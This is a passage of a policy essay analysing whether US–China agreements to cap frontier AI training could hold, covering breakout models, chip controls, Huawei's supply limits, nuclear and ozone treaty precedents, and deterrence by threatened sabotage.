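Denial may therefore be useful in an agreement. Chip controls slow the follower's own research, while protection against theft and distillation slows copying. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, and halving the rate of copying raises it to 14.9. Chip controls would also make the window shrink more slowly as the pause went on, a benefit these figures leave out. Anthropic argues that democracies should keep their lead in compute so that they can set the rules for AI. In Gan's model, the same lead also gives more time to respond to a breakout by the follower.

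But the leader can also break out of the agreement, and denying chips to the follower doesn't prevent that. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that response time also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the agreement ends at month 12.4 no matter how few chips the follower gets.

Denial could even shorten an agreement by making the leader more likely to win a race. The follower would then expect less control both under the agreement and in a race, so it would be more tempted to break out. If the leader expects 55% of control instead of 50%, the last month in which the agreement is worthwhile falls from 18.9 to 10.8. Gan does not combine this effect with the longer catch-up time, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

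### How much the model can support

In this model, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time under the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating. Cheating leaves a government no better off on average, because it gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is discovered. If both governments spent everything they gained from the agreement on monitoring, a breakout on the first day would still succeed 51% of the time. Holding that chance to 10% would take six times the minimum monitoring, which neither government would pay for. Gan assumes that governments care only about the average result, but a defence ministry would probably care a great deal about a two-in-three chance that a rival's breakout succeeds.

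Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will race even after signing the agreement and paying for inspections. An agreement that meets Gan's condition could therefore hold, but it may still fail.

The cost of monitoring includes staff and equipment. It excludes the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. The amount of monitoring needed rises by about 70% in the first 18 months. If that means more intrusive inspections, one of the governments might refuse them on security grounds well before month 18.9.

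Gan also treats a follower that overtakes the paused leader as having gained a decisive advantage. In the simulation, though, even a leader that pauses for the full 36 months reaches the top level first, at month 39.6, because it restarts with far more compute. The shrinking window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to disable the leader's data centres.

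The payoffs are based on lower risks than the simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With the simulation's risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is not credible at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and an agreement is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe instead, the agreement is worth so little that it ends almost immediately. For an agreement to hold, governments would have to fear a catastrophe enough to pay for inspections, but not so much that they would let a cheater win rather than race.

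### Would a cap on chip production stop the clock?

If compute stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling, and in Gan's model an agreement that was worthwhile at the start would remain so. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a worldwide moratorium on making AI chips. Rivals could check compliance fairly easily, since only a few dozen advanced factories matter, and satellite images and electricity use would help reveal whether a factory had shut down. In mid-2025 they cited forecasts that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so a moratorium's value depends heavily on how early it starts. They think a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without rules for existing chips or research.

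That seems optimistic, because better training methods can substitute for chips, and researchers can develop many of them on very small clusters. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that even a cap at the compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2 would have allowed half of the 36 innovations it examined. It concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

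Compute in Gan's scenario has grown about ninefold by month 18.9. If a gain in efficiency counts as extra compute, it is possible to estimate how long the same growth would take under other conditions:

| What keeps growing during the pause | Growth per year | Months until ninefold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, at Gan's rate | 4-fold | 19 |
| Chips, at OpenAI's recent rate | 2.2-fold | 33 |
| Methods only, lowest estimate | 3-fold | 24 |
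| Methods only, highest estimate | 60-fold | 6 |
| Chips at Gan's rate and methods at the lowest | 12-fold | 11 |

These figures are rough. For compute that doubles every three months, the same shortcut gives 9.5 months, while Gan's full calculation gives 10.9. OpenAI's rate is from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which also estimates that each tenfold increase in scale will lengthen lead times by about a year. Even without a cap, chip growth could therefore be slower than Gan assumes.

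A production cap alone might extend an agreement by only a few months, or not at all if methods improve quickly. It would achieve much more if combined with limits on research, but those are far harder to check. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research and sends new chips to monitored sites, which makes secret use difficult, but a government that openly left the agreement could still seize the chips. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. He considers progress in methods almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a published technique.

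In Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes destroying the chips added since the deal if the deal breaks down, to keep compute built up during a pause from enabling a very fast takeoff afterwards. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could control kill switches in the other's new data centres, or the countries could build these centres abroad, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

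Destroying the new chips would bring compute back to its level at the start of the pause and restore much of the lost response window, but it would not affect hidden chips. Each government would also have to give its rival the power to shut down a growing part of its own economy, and the rival might use that power in an unrelated dispute.

### Why a higher cap leaves less time

Gan's window is the time a follower needs to catch a paused leader, whereas breakout time is the time a violator would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. In September 2026, supporters of a limit based on breakout time argued that a higher cap leaves less time to react, because more capable AI speeds up research on its successor. By their reasoning, going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous system would take less time than going from 60% to 80%.

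Gan's scenario has the same feature. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway to the top level and only about three for the rest. If the pause begins at the starting level, a secret programme with the leader's compute would initially need 18 months to reach the top, and 6.5 months once the pause has lasted two years. If the pause begins halfway, the same formula gives about three months at first and less than one month after two years, which would leave inspectors very little time to find the programme.

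Coe and Vaynman argue that a higher limit on warheads needs less monitoring. A higher cap on AI training might likewise be easier to monitor while models contribute little to AI research. But unlike warheads, AI models increasingly help to build better models. Once they contribute a lot, a small violation could quickly lead to a large advantage.

Supporters of the breakout-time approach want a margin of at least two to three years, so that governments would still have about a year if the estimate were badly wrong. Governments could get that margin by lowering the cap or by permitting fewer chips, and each can partly substitute for the other. A country with fewer chips needs longer to get from the same cap to a dangerous system.

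The most capable models may already be too close to the dangerous level for a margin of that size. If so, governments would have to cut the number of permitted chips sharply or delete existing models, and rivals could not verify the deletion.

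## Whether control of chips helps or hinders an agreement

In Gan's model, keeping chips from a rival gives a government more time to respond to a breakout. But the rival first has to accept the agreement, and analysts disagree about whether American control over chips makes that more likely. Some think control makes a limit enforceable and gives the United States something to trade. Others think it drives China to build its own chip supply, makes any limit look like a way to lock in the American lead, and leaves the United States with little reason to bind itself.

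### Chokepoints as a means of enforcement

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that controls at a few points in the supply chain would do much to sustain a pause. One such point is ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to smuggle. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for mirrors. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the whole supply chain.

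A supplier can use such a chokepoint to enforce a treaty by selling to countries that comply and refusing those that cheat. That would work well against most countries but less well against China, because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines there, so Washington and The Hague cannot threaten to cut off that supply. They could still cut off older lithography machines, spare parts, design software and rented computing power.

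Control of the chokepoints is also divided among several governments. The United States has influence over ASML partly because the company makes its light sources in San Diego, but Washington could not promise China an EUV machine without Dutch consent. The other main suppliers are in Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and a treaty that relied on the supply chain would need most of those countries to cooperate for as long as it lasted.

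### What Washington could offer China

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", shows how control of chips could become part of a bargain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. The proposal is one of 43 works that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

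Such a bargain with China would work only if the United States offered something that China wants and that Washington could withdraw if China cheated. Finished chips meet the second condition fairly well, since a seller can stop deliveries, but the Chinese government doesn't seem to want them much. It has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to help domestic chipmakers, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that H200 deliveries to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

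China would value chipmaking machines much more, because they would raise the output of its own factories for years. For the same reason, they would be risky to trade. Once the machines were installed, the United States would lose much of its means of enforcement.

Rented computing power fits both conditions best. It accounts for about a fifth of China's AI compute, and for a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s. The owner of a foreign data centre can end a customer's access in minutes. Chinese companies also want it. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year, VOA reports.

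The licence requirement that BIS introduced in November therefore let Washington bargain with something it had previously let Chinese companies have without asking for anything in return. But BIS has not said what would qualify for a licence, and its rule does not connect licences to limits on training.

### Has denial created a Chinese supply?

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that American controls moved capability rather than stopping it. His main example is the Mate 60 Pro, a Huawei phone whose 7-nanometre chip SMIC made within a year of the 2022 controls.

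The example is weaker than it looks, because China wanted its own supply of chips regardless of the controls. The Chinese government had set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and analysts at TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in July 2022, three months before the controls began. The controls probably changed how many Chinese companies were willing to buy domestic chips. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, firms that once saw these chips as a back-up plan now treat them as a priority. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia. It has since been training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

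How much this weakens American control depends on how many chips China can make. Epoch AI has estimated the output of Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, and compared it with Nvidia's:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| Computing power, 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 0.88 million | 23 million | Under 4% |
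| Computing power, 2028, with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% |
| The same, plus ten times as much smuggled memory | 11 million | Nearly 100 million | About 11% |
| Computing power, 2030, on optimistic assumptions | 12–18 million | Nearly 100 million (its 2028 level) | 12–18% |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result by a different method. It assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026, which is more than Epoch AI expects, and 4 million in 2027, yet still finds that Huawei's output falls from 4% of Nvidia's computing power to 2%. Its title calls for keeping the controls, so it is not neutral, but the two estimates for 2026 agree closely.

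Memory is the main reason Huawei's output stays so low. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026. Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, which South Korean firms started shipping in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of the output is usable.

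Processors are less of a constraint. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that SMIC's advanced capacity would be 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, while Huawei would need at most 20,000 to make millions of processor dies. But SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

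Figures for China's total computing power look more impressive. A Chinese official put the total at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An exaflop here is 10^18 operations a second, so the total equals about 2.6 million H100s if the official was counting 16-bit operations. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts 4.6 million, including rented chips. Before the November rule, it expected 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of that on American-designed chips, ServerNews reports. Much of China's growth has therefore come from hardware that the United States controls at least on paper. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smuggled chips alone made up about a third of China's total at the end of 2025.

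Refusing to sell China finished chips sends customers to Huawei, and they find faults in its software that Huawei can then fix. Withholding lithography machines and memory instead limits how many customers Huawei can supply. Some American officials have tried to use this difference. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20 by saying the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

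That plan depends on Beijing letting the chips in. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a Global Times article, quotes observers who consider the move to Chinese chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. Global Times is a state newspaper and would be expected to report this view, but China's treatment of the H200 supports it. Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, says the commercial reason is that Chinese chips are weaker but their supply is guaranteed. If he is right, Washington could not restore China's old dependence by lifting the controls.

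### How few chips a violator needs

In a race, a country with 4% of its rival's chip output is far behind. Under a treaty, the question is whether that output is enough for a forbidden training run. On the same assumption as in earlier examples, that a job achieves 40% of the chips' peak speed, the time needed is:

| Chips used | H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4's estimated size) |
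|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's whole output for 2026 | 880,000 | 47 minutes | 3 days | 16 days |
| Only the chips with Chinese HBM | About 120,000 | 6 hours | 24 days | 4 months |

In practice, China could not do this so quickly, because the chips are divided among many companies and Huawei's software wastes more of a chip's speed than Nvidia's does. Half of the 2026 output also has slower memory, which makes it better suited to running models than to training them. Huawei's flagship data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American site, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). But a government that wanted one very large training run could pool chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* therefore argues that national totals matter less than whether China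 can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory.

The erosion argument is therefore weak as a claim that China will soon match American output, but much stronger as a claim that chokepoints can no longer enforce a cap on their own. Even with no foreign memory and no smuggling, China could make enough chips in a year to break any cap now under discussion. Inspectors would need access to SMIC, CXMT and Huawei's data centres, which only the Chinese government can grant. Chokepoints would still limit how far and how fast China could exceed the cap, which has some value to the other side.

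### Whether a larger lead makes a limit easier to accept

Amodei argues in his September essay that democracies should keep their lead over China as large as possible, because it gives them "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". He warns that Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down by more than their lead.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would seem large enough for the United States to slow down. People in Washington told her that tighter controls would make the country more comfortable with slowing down, but when she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China now rests on claims about its talent, electricity and data that have little to do with how strong its best models are. The aim of getting ahead first could then become a reason to put off regulation indefinitely.

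Qian relies mostly on conversations and her reading of American policy, which cannot prove that no lead would be enough. But events since 2025 fit her view better than Amodei's. The American share of the world's computing power has kept growing, and the administration has not softened its position on binding limits.

Amodei's own reasoning also implies that a lead would allow only a short slowdown. The Institute for Progress estimates that the best Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind, although the United States has some 16 times as much computing power for training. ChinaTalk estimates that the November rule would add six months to the lead, provided the Commerce Department enforces it. Together these would allow the United States to slow down by about a year. People who want a pause usually have in mind ten years or more, and the United States could not pause for that long without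 an agreement, however strict its export controls were.

Chinese leaders would also have to believe that a cap was more than a way to keep them behind. Governments have faced this problem before, including in negotiations over the atomic bomb.

### Who gives up what first: the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. The authority would punish violators, and no country could use its Security Council veto to prevent this. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

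The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. Neither government would risk going first. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that a rival will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. In an AI treaty, the order of steps would matter as much as the cap itself. China would have good reason to refuse a treaty that required it to open its chip factories to inspectors at once but let American companies keep using models trained far above the cap and let Washington wait to lift its export controls.

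The case does not prove that a better sequence would have worked. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he may never have intended to accept inspectors. The historians Hatz cites also blame American secrecy, domestic politics and the beginning of the Cold War. The American position is also different today because China has models only months behind the best American ones, so it has something to offer in return, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb to give up in 1946.

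### Unequal limits under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that states sometimes accept unequal limits if they get something in return. The treaty let the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, while all other members promised not to acquire any. In exchange, the other members got a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Many also gained assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons. About 190 states belong to the treaty.

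Supplier controls supported this bargain. In 1974 India, which had not joined, exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters of nuclear technology then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed which equipment to withhold from countries without proper safeguards. Most of the world had already accepted the rule that these controls helped to enforce. With AI, the United States has started denying technology to others before countries have agreed on a rule.

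This precedent fits relations between the two AI powers and everyone else. Countries without frontier developers might promise not to train above a cap if they got cheap access to good models and to enough computing power for training below the cap. The precedent is a poor fit for relations between the United States and China, because China would be unlikely to accept a role like that of a non-nuclear state. It stayed outside the treaty until 1992, long after it had its own bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues add that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

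The bargain has also only partly held. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever joining the treaty, North Korea left in 2003 and built them too, and many members complain that the five recognized nuclear powers have not disarmed. An AI treaty that promised poorer countries benefits later would probably draw the same kind of complaint, and much sooner if the technology kept changing every few months.

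### Leading by example: the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The United States, then the largest producer, banned them in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before a treaty limited them. European governments did much less. The ban gave American negotiators a reason to want rules for everyone, because American companies already bore costs that their foreign competitors avoided.

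The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and required all members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out would lose export markets, so refusing to join no longer brought a commercial advantage. Developing countries got ten extra years, and from 1990 a fund paid for their switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member has now ratified the protocol.

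The United States had combined restraint at home with denial to outsiders, and its restraint made the denial look fair. Its chip policy in 2026 includes only the denial. If Congress capped American training runs and offered to drop export controls for any country that adopted the same cap, Chinese officials would find it much harder to call the controls a tool of dominance.

Protecting the ozone layer was easier than limiting frontier training in several ways. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, and DuPont, the largest CFC maker, backed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to profit from selling the substitutes. AI developers have no equally profitable substitute for frontier training, although some chipmakers might earn as much from chips that only run finished models. No country hoped to use CFCs to defeat another. Countries could also detect cheating on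 CFCs from abroad by measuring the air, which would not reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in one banned CFC in the atmosphere, and others then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of it to eastern China.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states could prevent a bid for superintelligence without a treaty, by threatening to wreck it. The paper, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

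Hendrycks and colleagues start from the fear that whoever controls superintelligence could dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore try to stop any state that approached it. They would begin by spying on its projects. If they saw a dangerous bid under way, they could use insiders or hackers to damage it secretly, then attack its power supply or cooling more openly, and finally bomb its data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to make such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that large data centres are so vulnerable that something like this deterrence already exists. They recommend making it more stable by stating in advance what would trigger an attack, placing data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough to avoid false alarms.

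Whether the threat deters depends on how often sabotage would work and what it would cost the target. Let V be what a state gains over its present position if its bid succeeds, L what it loses if sabotage stops the bid, and s the chance that sabotage works. The state is better off not trying if:

s > V ÷ (V + L)

If a successful bid gains 4 and a sabotaged one loses 1, rivals need an 80% chance of stopping the bid to deter it. If the attack would also start a war, raising the loss to 6, a 40% chance is enough. To deter a bid, sabotage therefore has to be very reliable or threaten a much greater loss than broken machines.

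Critics doubt that states could rely on sabotage to stop a rival's AI programme. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether attacks could stop a programme that a state had dispersed and protected, and warned that they could lead to war. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that there is no clear trigger, because AI progress is gradual, unlike a nuclear attack, and a government may not know how far along its rival is. Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage against a high-technology programme, supports some of this doubt. The computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them within months.

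Hendrycks replied in September 2025 with Adam Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that deterrence has never needed perfect information or precise red lines, only enough risk to make an attempt unattractive. Leading AI projects employ thousands of people and have weak security, so rivals should be able to learn a good deal about them. They suggest that the trigger be the point at which AI systems carry out AI research with little human involvement. The argument about spying is fairly convincing for today's companies. The suggested trigger is less convincing because automation of research is itself gradual, which makes it hard to say how much automation should lead a foreign government to bomb. Anthropic reports that its models "led" under 1% of its AI research work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

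Control of chips also affects this balance, which depends on the threat of sabotage being mutual. A state with most of the world's data centres has more to lose from sabotage, but it can also spread its work over more sites, so China might be able to delay one American project without stopping the others.

MAIM also gives states reasons to hide what inspectors would need to see under a later treaty. A government that fears attack will want to bury its data centres and keep their locations secret. The Cold War powers faced a similar problem with missile defences, which threatened to make one side safe enough to strike first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting those defences so that both would remain vulnerable. Deterrence by sabotage would probably need a similar agreement on where data centres may be built and how much rivals may see.

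It is therefore a poor substitute for a treaty, though it could lead states towards one. Two governments that each believed the other could wreck their largest projects would gain less from racing, and both would want a cheaper way than sabotage to learn what the other was doing. Khoja later moved in this direction, proposing that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's laboratories. But fear of sabotage could also lead to a mistaken strike, and no one knows which outcome is more likely.

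### What access to markets can and cannot buy

States without frontier developers cannot threaten to stop training, but they buy a large share of what developers sell. According to PYMNTS, LaForge and Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and pre-release tests. Together, these economies are roughly as large as the American one. LaForge and Orr also want the governments to share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system so that each doesn't have to build its own.

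A developer will accept such a condition if it costs less than leaving the market. Suppose these countries provide 30% of a company's profit. The company would agree to tests and audits that cost 2% of its profit, and even to burdensome rules that cost 20%. It would probably leave if the condition were a training cap that made it fall behind the frontier and lose most of its profit everywhere. Market access is therefore a good way to get testing, but a poor way to get a cap unless the United States or China imposes the same condition on its own market.

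Companies are willing to withhold products from a market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release some of its new models in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Companies would find it harder to abandon a group of countries than a single one, but the group's members would have to stay united while their own businesses complained about missing the best models. Some members would be tempted to defect and attract the developers that the others had shut out.

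American control of chips makes an agreement harder to reach. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies. Governments that depend on American chips and models must consider such a threat before they impose conditions of their own.

Amir thinks middle powers can bring rivals together and draft standards but cannot enforce a pause. This is true of most of them, including his own country, Australia, but it understates what a few could do through the supply chain. The EU, South Korea and Japan, all on LaForge and Orr's list of middle powers, between them have ASML, Zeiss, the leading makers of HBM and suppliers of essential chemicals. They could refuse to supply any country that would not accept a limit, including the United States. South Korea alone could considerably slow the growth of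 American computing power by withholding memory.

None of them has suggested anything like it. Samsung and SK Hynix earn enormous sums from this trade, and South Korea and Japan both rely on the United States for defence. Their control over supplies is more likely to help an agreement that Washington already supports than to force Washington into one.

### New controls three days before a summit

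BIS filed its rule on rented computing power on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met. The two leaders still agreed in general terms on human involvement in military decisions and on minimal guardrails, but they set no limit on training.

The meeting counts against both the claim that new controls always make cooperation impossible and the claim that control makes the United States readier to accept a limit. The chip rule gave Xi an obvious occasion to cancel or to refuse any commitment on AI, and China's commerce ministry called it an abuse of export controls, but the summit went ahead. The next day, Bessent insisted that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and he gave no sign that the United States had become readier to accept a limit. His department had directed the writing of the chip rule and was also leading the talks with China.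 He evidently saw no conflict between restricting Chinese computing power and discussing common risks.

Beyond that, the sequence is poor evidence. The two governments had been preparing their AI dialogue since the summer, so the soft commitments may have been nearly ready before BIS acted. No one can know what Xi would have offered without the rule. Neither government had publicly proposed a limit on training, so one was very unlikely in November with or without the rule. Both theories predict the lack of a limit, so it does little to help choose between them.

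Beijing may also have reacted mildly because it did not yet know how much the rule would hurt. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to get licences. On 23 November Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive under pressure from Trump, and ChinaTalk took this as a reason to doubt that the Commerce Department would enforce the rule at all. A year earlier, when China expected an American control to cut off many of its companies, it threatened to restrict rare earths, and both governments backed down.

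American officials do not appear to have offered China licences, or anything else, in return for a limit on training, so the summit does not show how Xi would have answered such an offer.
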